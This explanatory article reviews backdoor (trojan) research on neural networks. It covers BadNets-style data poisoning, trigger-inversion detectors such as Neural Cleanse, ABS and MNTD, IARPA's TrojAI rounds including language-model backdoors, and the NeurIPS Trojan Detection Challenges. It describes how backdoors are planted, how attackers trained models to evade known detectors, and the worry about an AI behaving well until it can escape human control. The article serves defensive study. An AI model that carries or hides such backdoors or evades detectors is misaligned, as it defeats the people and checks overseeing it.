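# IARPA's TrojAI program, academic backdoor research and the Trojan Detection Challenges

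## What is a backdoor in a trained model, and how did researchers first detect one?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an AI model. The model works normally unless its input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a text. The model then produces the output the attacker wants, called the target. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

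Academic security researchers began working on ways to find backdoors in 2017. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI program in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. The Trojan Detection Challenges were open contests at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. The three efforts addressed much the same problem, often with related methods, and comparing them helps show what each added and which ideas came from the others.

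### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls it the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), written by the organisers of the 2022 contest, also lists a 2013 work by Geigel among the first demonstrations of such attacks.

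Gu and colleagues consider two situations in which a stranger controls a model's training. Because training a large neural network is expensive, a user may send the network's design and the training data to an outside company, which returns the trained parameters (the numbers the network has learned). Or the user may download a ready-made model and retrain part of it for a new task. The user can measure the model's accuracy on examples withheld from the trainer, but a backdoored model passes this check because none of those examples contains the trigger. Since the user has fixed the network's architecture, the attacker can't add a separate component to detect the trigger, so the same parameters have to do both the ordinary task and the hidden one.

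An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, changes their labels to the target and trains the network on both the originals and the copies. In their main experiment, Gu and colleagues used photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings). The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. A network trained only on clean images had an average accuracy of 90.0% on clean signs, and the three backdoored networks had 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. But the backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits. The share of triggered inputs that produce the target label is called the attack success rate. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop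 sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Some of the damage does not show in the averages. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop. On the simpler task of recognising handwritten digits, an attack with a single bright pixel as the trigger raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

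Gu and colleagues then found that retraining a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor. They replaced the last layers and kept the earlier ones, a common form of transfer learning that an unsuspecting user might use. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of triggered ones. In a Swedish network built from a US network without a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy much less, from 72.7% to 70.2%. When the attacker first multiplied the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The test measured lost accuracy, not how often the trigger produced a label chosen by the attacker, so it shows a weaker effect than the stop-sign attack.

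Two later attacks need less from the attacker. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker, such as an insider on a data collection team, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few examples to the training set. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face recognition training set of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. For one of their triggers, the attacker blends a faint pattern, such as a Hello Kitty drawing, into the whole image instead of covering one corner. A blended trigger can therefore change every pixel, which matters for detectors that look for small patches.

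The other attack needs the model but none of its original training data, so inspecting that data would not reveal the attack. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) choose a few neurons inside a trained network and compute a trigger that strongly activates them. They then reconstruct artificial inputs for each output label and retrain the later layers on these inputs with and without the trigger. Across five applications, the attack added an average of 2.35 percentage points of error.

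### Data, inputs or whole models

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) sort the early detection methods into three groups, according to where the defender looks for a backdoor.

One way to detect a backdoor is to search the training set for poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method, which examines the activations that training examples produce inside the network. The method requires the training data, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has, and it does not work against an attacker who alters the parameters directly.

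Defenders can also screen inputs as they arrive. A method called STRIP heavily perturbs each input and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The predicted label changes for an ordinary image, but a triggered image tends to keep the target label because the trigger overrides everything else in the image. The defender must run this check on every input for as long as the model is in use, and learns about the backdoor only when someone tries to use it.

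The remaining option is to check the whole model for a backdoor before deployment, without having seen a triggered input. Xu and colleagues argue that this is harder but more widely useful, since a single check covers all later use. TrojAI and the NeurIPS contests both took this approach.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for a suspiciously small trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), introduced the best-known early method for checking a whole model for a backdoor. To make a clean network label pictures of many different things as, say, "speed limit", one normally has to change a lot of each picture, but if the network has a backdoor for that label, adding the trigger is enough. The defender can therefore measure, for every label, how small a change will make the network assign that label to all inputs, and check whether one label is far easier to reach than the rest.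 This kind of search is called trigger inversion.

The defender needs the model and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ is an image of the same size as the input. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original there. Applying the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

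Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it completely. For a label y the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise, over the clean images,

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the network's prediction and ℓ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network predicts y. The second term, the L1 norm of the mask, is the sum of the mask's values and penalises large triggers. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate trigger makes the network classify more than 99% of the images as y.

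Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can carry out the search, just as it trains a network. The defender repeats the search for each label, so a network with ten labels yields ten candidate triggers and ten mask sizes.

The last step is to decide whether any label's mask is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues find the median mask size, compute each mask's distance from it, and take the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation. They multiply this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. A label's anomaly index is its mask's distance from the median size divided by the scaled deviation. They flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

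In an invented example, ten labels have mask sizes of 52, 48, 55, 47, 50, 53, 49, 51, 46 and 12. The median is 49.5 and the median distance from it is 2.5. The last label lies 37.5 below the median, so its index is 37.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 10.1, far above the threshold. The next most unusual size, 55, has an index of about 1.5. The method uses the median because, with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the small mask would inflate the spread and reduce its own index to about 2.9.

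Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models, four made using BadNets and two from the Trojaning Attack, along with clean versions of each. All the backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones stayed below 2, though the sample was very small. The method was less accurate at identifying which labels were backdoored. In a face recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one but also 23 that were not backdoored.

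The search does not necessarily return the trigger that the attacker planted, because it looks for the smallest change that works, and changes other than the attacker's trigger may work too. In the BadNets models, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar to the original trigger. For one of the Trojaning Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image, with a mask of size 311 against 3,481 for the original.

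### Where the search fails

Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers. If the planted trigger covers much of the image, the smallest mask for the target label may be about as large as the masks for the other labels, so the target label doesn't stand out. In Wang and colleagues' tests on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14. The limit varies with the task, and in the face network, which has many labels, they could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a rival method, reported a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. There, Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones.

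The method also depends on a single change moving inputs of every class to the target. An attacker can train a trigger to work on only one source class, so that a sticker turns stop signs into speed limits but leaves other signs alone, and then no small mask sends every sign to "speed limit". Wang and colleagues suggest running the search for each pair of source and target labels, which worked in a test on handwritten digits. But this multiplies the computation by the number of labels, and the full search on the face network already took more than five hours. An "all-to-all" backdoor, which shifts every digit to the next one up, also defeats the basic method because it has no single target.

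A third problem is the unintended trigger, an input change that produces the target class although nobody planted it. Networks learn strong features of each class, and adding a picture of one to another image can change the model's answer. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something that looked like a wing the other 40%. For "deer" it produced what seemed to be an antler. TrojAI's researchers later found such weaknesses in clean models and called them "natural trojans". They complicate detection, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it without having tampered with the training.

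Finally, some triggers have no fixed pattern. For example, an attacker can use a photo filter that makes the whole picture yellowish, which changes each image differently. No single mask and pattern can describe this trigger. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) starts from this limit of pixel-based searches.

### ABS: stimulating single neurons

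Liu and colleagues tried to guide the search with information from inside the network. Their method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), is named after the practice of applying a current to brain cells and observing the effect. They reasoned that training on a uniform trigger should produce at least one neuron that represents it, and that this neuron should push the network towards the target label whatever else is in the image.

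ABS runs the network on a clean image, then varies one neuron while holding the others in its layer at their observed values. In the paper's illustration, the neuron has a value of 20 on an ordinary image. Raising it to around 70 makes the output for one label jump from 0.1 to 1.2, overtaking the others. If the same jump appears with images of every other class, ABS marks the neuron as suspect.

A neuron for a harmless feature may also behave this way, so ABS confirms its suspicion by searching for an input pattern that drives the neuron to the dangerous value while disturbing neighbouring neurons as little as possible. This is usually impossible for a neuron that works jointly with many others. If ABS finds a pattern, it adds it to clean images not used in the search and records how many change to the target label. ABS can also search for a simple image transformation instead of a patch,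 which lets it detect photo filters used as triggers.

One clean image per label is enough, because a planted shortcut should be detectable from any starting image. Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, many times the number used to test Neural Cleanse. For most backdoored models, the recovered trigger had an attack success rate of 90% to 100%. The lowest rate was 77%, on a traffic sign detector whose clean version scored 5%. But some clean CIFAR-10 models reached 80%, again with patterns resembling antlers. Backdoored and clean models separated well within each task, but no single cut-off would have worked for every task.

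ABS also assumes that one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that spreads the backdoor over several interacting neurons could make the method ineffective, and that testing groups of neurons would greatly enlarge the search.

### MNTD: learning to recognise backdoored models

Xu and colleagues' method, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), classifies whole networks as clean or backdoored without looking for a trigger.

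They report its results as AUROC, as does most later work. A detector gives every model a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose, in another invented example, that three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so despite the 0.89, a user who flagged every model scoring above 0.5 in this example would miss one backdoored model and wrongly flag one clean model.

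In MNTD, the defender first trains 2,048 clean "shadow models" and 2,048 with backdoors, all for the same task as the suspect model. The backdoors vary at random in the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, and in the target label. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the models under test. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the models under test, because the defender had only 2% of the training data.

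The defender then feeds ten query inputs to each shadow model and joins the answers into one list of numbers. A small network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from this list whether the model has a backdoor. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the meta-classifier so that the answers best separate models with backdoors from those without. The defender can then judge a new model using only its answers to these ten queries, without access to its parameters.

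In Xu and colleagues' tests on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, MNTD's average AUROC was about 0.97. For patch triggers, it scored 0.998 on handwritten digits and 0.920 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.924 and 0.537 for Neural Cleanse. For all-to-all backdoors, which the shadow models had not included, MNTD scored 0.9995 and 0.986 on the same datasets, while Neural Cleanse was near chance at 0.515 and 0.523. These results come from MNTD's inventors and from small networks, but the all-to-all figures are consistent with how Neural Cleanse works.

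An attacker who knows MNTD's queries and meta-classifier can add the suspicion score to the training objective and produce a backdoored model that looks clean. This attack always worked in the tests. Xu and colleagues then built a version that draws the meta-classifier's parameters at random, keeps them hidden from the attacker, and tunes only the queries. Against the same kind of attacker, this version's AUROC averaged about 0.89, with a low of 0.76 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

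The method also requires lengthy preparation. Training the shadow models for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, though checking a model afterwards took under three milliseconds. Larger networks require much more computation for this training. For a task with photographs of cats and dogs, Xu and colleagues trained only 64 shadow models of each architecture, and the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90 on architectures that the meta-classifier had not been trained on.

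## How did TrojAI build on the academic work?

Like Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, TrojAI was meant to check finished models before use. According to IARPA's official *TrojAI* page, the agency presented the program to possible contractors on 26 February 2019 and published its call for proposals on 2 May, with a deadline of 25 July. Work began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of models and the removal of backdoors. The final report by Reese and colleagues is dated 23 January 2026.

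IARPA paid research teams, which it calls performers, to build detectors. The last four lead organisations were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the research institute SRI International and the contractor Peraton. University groups, including one at Purdue, worked with them. Four other organisations ran the tests: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

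Reese and colleagues say the academic literature was in its infancy in 2019 and name four foundational works: BadNets, the Trojaning Attack, Neural Cleanse and *Poison Frogs!*, which showed how to poison training data without giving any example a wrong label. They wrote this list in 2026, so it doesn't establish which papers shaped the original call. But BadNets clearly had an early influence. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) introduced NIST's part of the program with the example of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limits.

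### Testing detectors on hidden models

The inventors of the early detectors trained their own test models and ran their own software on them. TrojAI separated these jobs. Each round of the program was a test with its own task and leaderboard. For each round, the test team trained a collection of clean and backdoored models and normally divided them into a public training set, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set. It used the holdout set to check whether performers had tuned their detectors to the test set.

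A performer packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and uploaded it. NIST's computers ran the container on the hidden models, without a network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours. The test team kept the models hidden because researchers could otherwise have inspected them and solved cases manually. Outside teams could also enter if they named a contact at their institution, but Reese and colleagues got less involvement from the research community than they had hoped for.

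The test team also chose triggers that violated the assumptions behind early detectors. Some triggers worked on only one source class. The team trained models with these triggers on correctly labelled images of other classes with the same patch, so that the patch alone would not produce the target class. Other triggers worked only in one part of the image or in one colour. "Instagram" triggers applied a photo filter to the whole image. A model could have up to four triggers.

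In the early rounds, the main score was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3, and at 99% it is 4.6. Answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.69 per model, and the target for the early rounds was half that. Performers learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. In the August 2020 image round, one entry from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for answering 50% every time. The program later made AUROC its main measure.

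### More kinds of model, but fewer of them

TrojAI began with image classifiers in June 2020. It moved on to text in 2021, object detection and malware detection in 2022, reinforcement learning in 2023 and large language models in 2024. New academic attacks continued to influence the tests. Soon after the program began, the TrojDRL paper showed that a grey square in the corner of the screen could trigger a backdoor in an agent playing Atari games. The test team then built agents for simple grid worlds. In one of these, an agent that normally avoided lava walked into it after seeing five lava squares arranged in a cross. In several malware rounds, the team poisoned the training data without changing any labels.

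The team produced 19,264 models for the rounds, about 60 times as many as the inventors of ABS had used. About half of the team's models had backdoors. NIST also released unused models in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), warning that some might be poorly trained. The rounds varied greatly in size, as these figures from Reese and colleagues show.

| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout | Total |
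|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment in text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 2,664 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 144 | 432 |
| July 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 238 | 238 | 714 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | none | 24 |
| October 2024 | Language models | 11 | 136 | none | 147 |

The training sets shrank partly because the program aimed to produce detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. Language models are also expensive to train, and the largest in the program had 9 billion parameters.

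A small test set makes the scores much less certain. If half the test models have backdoors, the June 2020 test set gives 2,500 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and the April 2024 test set gives 36. On the smaller set, a single pair in the wrong order lowers the AUROC by almost 0.03. By a standard approximation, the standard error for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 is about 0.03 on the larger set and 0.10 on the smaller one. Random guessing has only a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score on the smaller set's 12 models, though a good but imperfect detector could also achieve one. The leaderboard's summary shows each team's best result, which tends to overstate the performance of teams that submit often, and the language model rounds had no holdout set to check for this.

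### Extending Neural Cleanse

The Purdue group's K-Arm speeds up Neural Cleanse's label-by-label search by dividing it into short steps and choosing which label to work on at each step. Its name refers to the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

K-Arm favours labels whose candidate trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly, since a planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one. The choice is partly random, so a label that starts badly can still be chosen later. In one TrojAI model, the target label had the smallest trigger after the first round of optimisation. In another, the target label's trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round, but K-Arm found the label because it also considered how quickly each trigger was shrinking. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm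 cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, with slightly better accuracy. Purdue's trigger inversion entries scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in the four image rounds from June 2020 to February 2021.

Text requires a further change because gradient descent makes many tiny adjustments, and a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be adjusted slightly. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue group, solves this by representing a word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. With an invented vocabulary of "good", "film" and "slow", the word "good" is (1, 0, 0), while (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) is a mixture that is mostly "film". PICCOLO replaces the step that splits text into tokens with matrix multiplications that accept such mixtures. The converted model behaves exactly like the original on real words, but gradients can pass through it.

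The search then works much as it does for images. PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probability of each candidate word until the model misclassifies the sentences. The words with the highest probabilities are likely parts of the trigger. They may not activate the backdoor by themselves, since the real trigger may be a phrase of unknown length. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model's classification depends unusually strongly on any of these words, and reports a backdoor if it does.

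The Purdue group tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and on two newer attacks from academic papers, and its AUROC was around 0.9 throughout. It came first in the April and May 2021 rounds, on sentiment analysis and recognising names in text. Purdue's entries scored 0.94 and 0.92, compared with 0.79 and 0.83 for Indiana University's trigger inversion.

Object detection made the search for triggers much larger, because a trigger may affect any of the many boxes a model draws around objects. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model in the August 2022 round, where the limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN starts with all the boxes and narrows the search to the most promising ones, which reduced the time to a few hundred seconds. It won the February 2023 round with an AUROC of 0.93.

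For language models, the group's BAIT method searches for the target output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will tend to complete it once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each possible first token to ordinary prompts and looks for continuations that the model produces with unusual confidence. It scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round, which suited this approach because the backdoors produced fixed text. The test team later trained backdoors that changed the content of an answer without producing fixed text, for example by adding an advertisement related to the user's question.

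### Reading the weights

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for signs of a backdoor without running the model. In ICSI's version, the defender calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values of the weight matrix, and trains a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. Like MNTD, this requires many labelled models, but TrojAI's performers could use the public training sets.

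Weight analysis was quick and often accurate. ICSI's detector scored 0.99 in the first malware round, where the models were small networks of two to seven layers, and took about ten minutes for the whole set. In the February 2023 object detection round it scored 0.75, and Peraton's linear detector was close to chance. Reese and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as the models grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many changes, each too small to stand out. They caution that the architectures differed, and that larger models have more features, so the classifier needs more training examples.

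Trigger inversion did better as models grew, and Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds. This conclusion depends partly on their broad definition of trigger inversion. Their table of trigger inversion results includes SRI's scores of 1.00 in two reinforcement learning rounds. The SRI method they describe for those rounds measures how strongly an agent's choices depend on each part of its input, and they acknowledge that it does not explicitly search for a trigger. The evidence is clearer in object detection, where ODSCAN was well ahead of weight analysis on the same round.

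### Detectors that did not transfer

The test team ran detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on models from all three rounds. Many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. An entry from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets, and SRI's February detectors did poorly on the earlier models. The team that included Purdue improved in this respect, and by February some of its detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

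These were all image classifiers, so the test covered only a modest change in conditions. Moving a method from images to text took substantial new work, as PICCOLO shows.

In the February round, the team also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from the Purdue team clearly overfit, doing very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. None of the teams examined did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that they had learned the test set's contents through repeated submissions.

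Different teams' detectors also made different mistakes. For the December 2020 round, the test team combined 17 detectors from three teams and got a cross-entropy of 0.148, well below that of any combination of one team's detectors.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

Natural trojans, the unintended triggers in clean models, caused false alarms in TrojAI too. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows standing on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Some of the program's researchers preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody had planted the triggers. Trigger inversion can find such a trigger but doesn't show how the model came to respond to it.

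The Purdue group's Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes a model label dogs as deer. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal neurons whose values, when swapped between dog and deer images, also swap the labels. These neurons represent the ordinary differences between the classes, such as antlers. It then does the same for dog images with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the pattern probably imitates a real feature of deer, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

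To estimate how common the problem was, the test team took each performer's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. This count measures shared false alarms, and the test team did not show that each of these models had a natural trojan.

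The cause is also unclear. The misjudged models had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input. But the Purdue group found that natural triggers were most common in models without adversarial training. The August 2020 round used such models, and only 2 of its 72 clean models fooled at least half of the detectors. The best detectors may already have filtered out natural triggers by then, so the remaining errors had other causes.

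### Weaker backdoors

Most TrojAI backdoors worked nearly every time. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, program manager Kristopher Reese estimated that attacks on some of the models succeeded 90% to 95% of the time. A real attacker might accept a lower success rate if that made the backdoor harder to find.

The test team therefore tried existing detectors on models with lower attack success rates. For question answering, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. The results were much worse for language models. Four detectors had scored perfectly in the April 2024 round, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the lowest was about chance. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but the result is a good reason not to treat the perfect scores as evidence that language model backdoors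 are easy to detect. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

### Removing a backdoor

In 2024 the program also tested methods for repairing models. It scored them by "fidelity", which multiplies the proportion by which the attack success rate falls by the proportion of normal performance that remains:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

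ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers it from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

For image classifiers, SRI reached a fidelity of at least 0.94 in the June 2024 round, while simply pruning weights scored 0.52. SRI's method compares the network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrects the new activity where necessary. SRI had trained the correction on known backdoored models for a similar task, so the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

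Language models were harder to repair. The best entry shown for the October 2024 round had a fidelity of 0.52, and after repair the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry lowered this to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a general knowledge test with four options per question.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that training a smaller model to imitate the original was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. But Reese and colleagues conclude that no method tested can guarantee a clean model. The test team could measure what remained of each backdoor because it had planted the trigger, which a real defender would not know.

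## What did the 2022 and 2023 Trojan Detection Challenges find?

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether detectors could still find backdoors that attackers had built to evade them. The 2023 contest moved from image classifiers to language models, and teams had to work out the exact triggers that the organisers had planted.

### Organisers and funding

Eleven researchers organised the 2022 contest, including Mantas Mazeika and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois, and Dan Hendrycks and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. The prize pool was $50,000, and sources differ on who paid for it. Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the contest's official website names it as the sponsor. But in June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, listed a $50,000 grant for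 the same prizes. FTX went bankrupt that November, shortly after the contest closed, so Open Philanthropy may have taken over the funding, but the organisers do not explain the difference.

Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The 2022 paper does not mention the Center, but the Center reports in its newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), that it "helped host" the 2023 contest. It also published the code that teams started from, *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), which credits 16 people, seven of whom had organised the 2022 contest. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward on the contest's tracks, but the source of the money is unclear.

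### Why the 2022 question was open

In earlier work, detectors such as PICCOLO often had an AUROC above 0.90 on existing attacks, but few researchers had studied backdoors designed to escape detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Here "undetectable" means that no program with a realistic running time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

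Their proof has two parts. The first applies to any classifier, but only when the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The second holds even when the defender can read every parameter, but it covers only certain simple models, in which most of the parameters are random numbers that training never changes.

If the assumptions are right, no practical detector can catch every backdoor in every model. Detectors may still work on ordinary networks, where training adjusts all the layers and the defender has the parameters. An attacker who only poisons some training data doesn't get this protection, because the proof concerns backdoors that the attacker constructs in a special way. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) say that such backdoors had been demonstrated only for toy models, but that it might be possible to extend them to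 transformers, the networks behind language models.

The organisers also feared that a future AI system might behave well until it had enough power to escape human control, and they regarded backdoors as the closest existing analogue.

### The five tracks

The organisers trained 8,000 image classifiers for the 2022 contest on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The triggers were either patches, as in BadNets, or faint patterns blended into the whole image. The organisers modified both attacks to make the backdoors harder to detect.

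In the detection track, teams received 1,000 labelled networks to learn from and had to score 1,000 others for signs of a backdoor. Two analysis tracks used only backdoored networks, 2,000 in each. Teams had to name the target label in one track and mark the trigger's position and shape in the other. In the evasion track, each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers built to escape detection, and the organisers ran detectors on them. For the final round, the organisers used one of the leading evasion methods to train 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and asked the teams to find the backdoored ones.

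Unlike TrojAI, this contest gave teams the test networks and withheld only the labels. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, each team could make five test submissions per track, a limit meant to reduce tuning to the test set. The rules also barred teams from training extra networks from scratch, which would have favoured those with more computing power. Seventy teams submitted entries.

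The organisers compared the entries with three older detectors, Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS. Mazeika and colleagues reported the following scores for the winners and these detectors.

| Track | Measure | Winner | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.737 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Trigger location | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% | 5.5% | not tested |
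| Final round | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.490 |

A team called Exness won the detection track with an AUROC of 0.9998. If half of the 1,000 test networks had backdoors, Exness scored the clean network as more likely to have a backdoor in only about 50 of the 250,000 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean network.

Locating the trigger was much harder. The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a team predicts a 10-by-10-pixel patch with the right size and vertical position but 5 pixels too far to the left. The patches share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the score is 33%. The winner averaged 28.4%, so its predictions were often in roughly the right area but seldom accurate. A network may also respond to triggers that nobody planted, although the organisers had reduced this problem by making the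 networks respond narrowly to the planted one.

The HRI team won both analysis tracks with an approach that included trigger inversion. The PurdueRutgers team came second in both, scoring 96.2% for the target label and 28.1% for the location. The team combined K-Arm with PixelBackdoor, another trigger inversion method. So the older idea of searching for a trigger still worked on these networks, even though Neural Cleanse did poorly.

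### Evading the known detectors

The organisers scored each entry in the evasion track by the highest AUROC that any of three detectors reached on it, so a lower score was better. The backdoors also needed an attack success rate above 97%. Standard backdoors scored 0.941, and the organisers' own hard-to-detect backdoors scored 0.739. The three best entries scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542.

The performance of one of the three detectors, MNTD, fell to about chance even though the organisers retrained it on each team's networks. In earlier tests by Xu and colleagues, the attacker who always beat MNTD knew the finished detector in advance. But the retrained version may have been easier to fool because it was trained on only about 160 backdoored networks at a time, far fewer than in those tests.

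The scoring was flawed because a team could improve its result by pushing the AUROC of the other two detectors, which used fixed rules, below 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 can still detect backdoors with better than chance accuracy if the user reverses its ranking, which turns a score of 0.3 into 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own method after allowing for this.

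The final round tested whether backdoors that evade known detectors also evade new ones. The organisers had planned to use the winning evasion method but used the second-placed NJUST team's instead. On the resulting networks, MNTD and ABS performed at chance and Neural Cleanse was only slightly better. But two teams, Di Tang and IUB, ranked every backdoored network above every clean one, and a third, Exness, came close with a score of 0.997. The round lasted only from 1 to 4 November.

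This is good evidence that a backdoor's success against existing detectors poorly predicts its success against new ones. But the order of turns favoured the defenders. The attackers prepared for three known detectors, and the defenders could then use different ones. A real attacker might adapt to the new detectors, but the contest gave the attackers no further turn to do so.

### How simple statistics of the weights won

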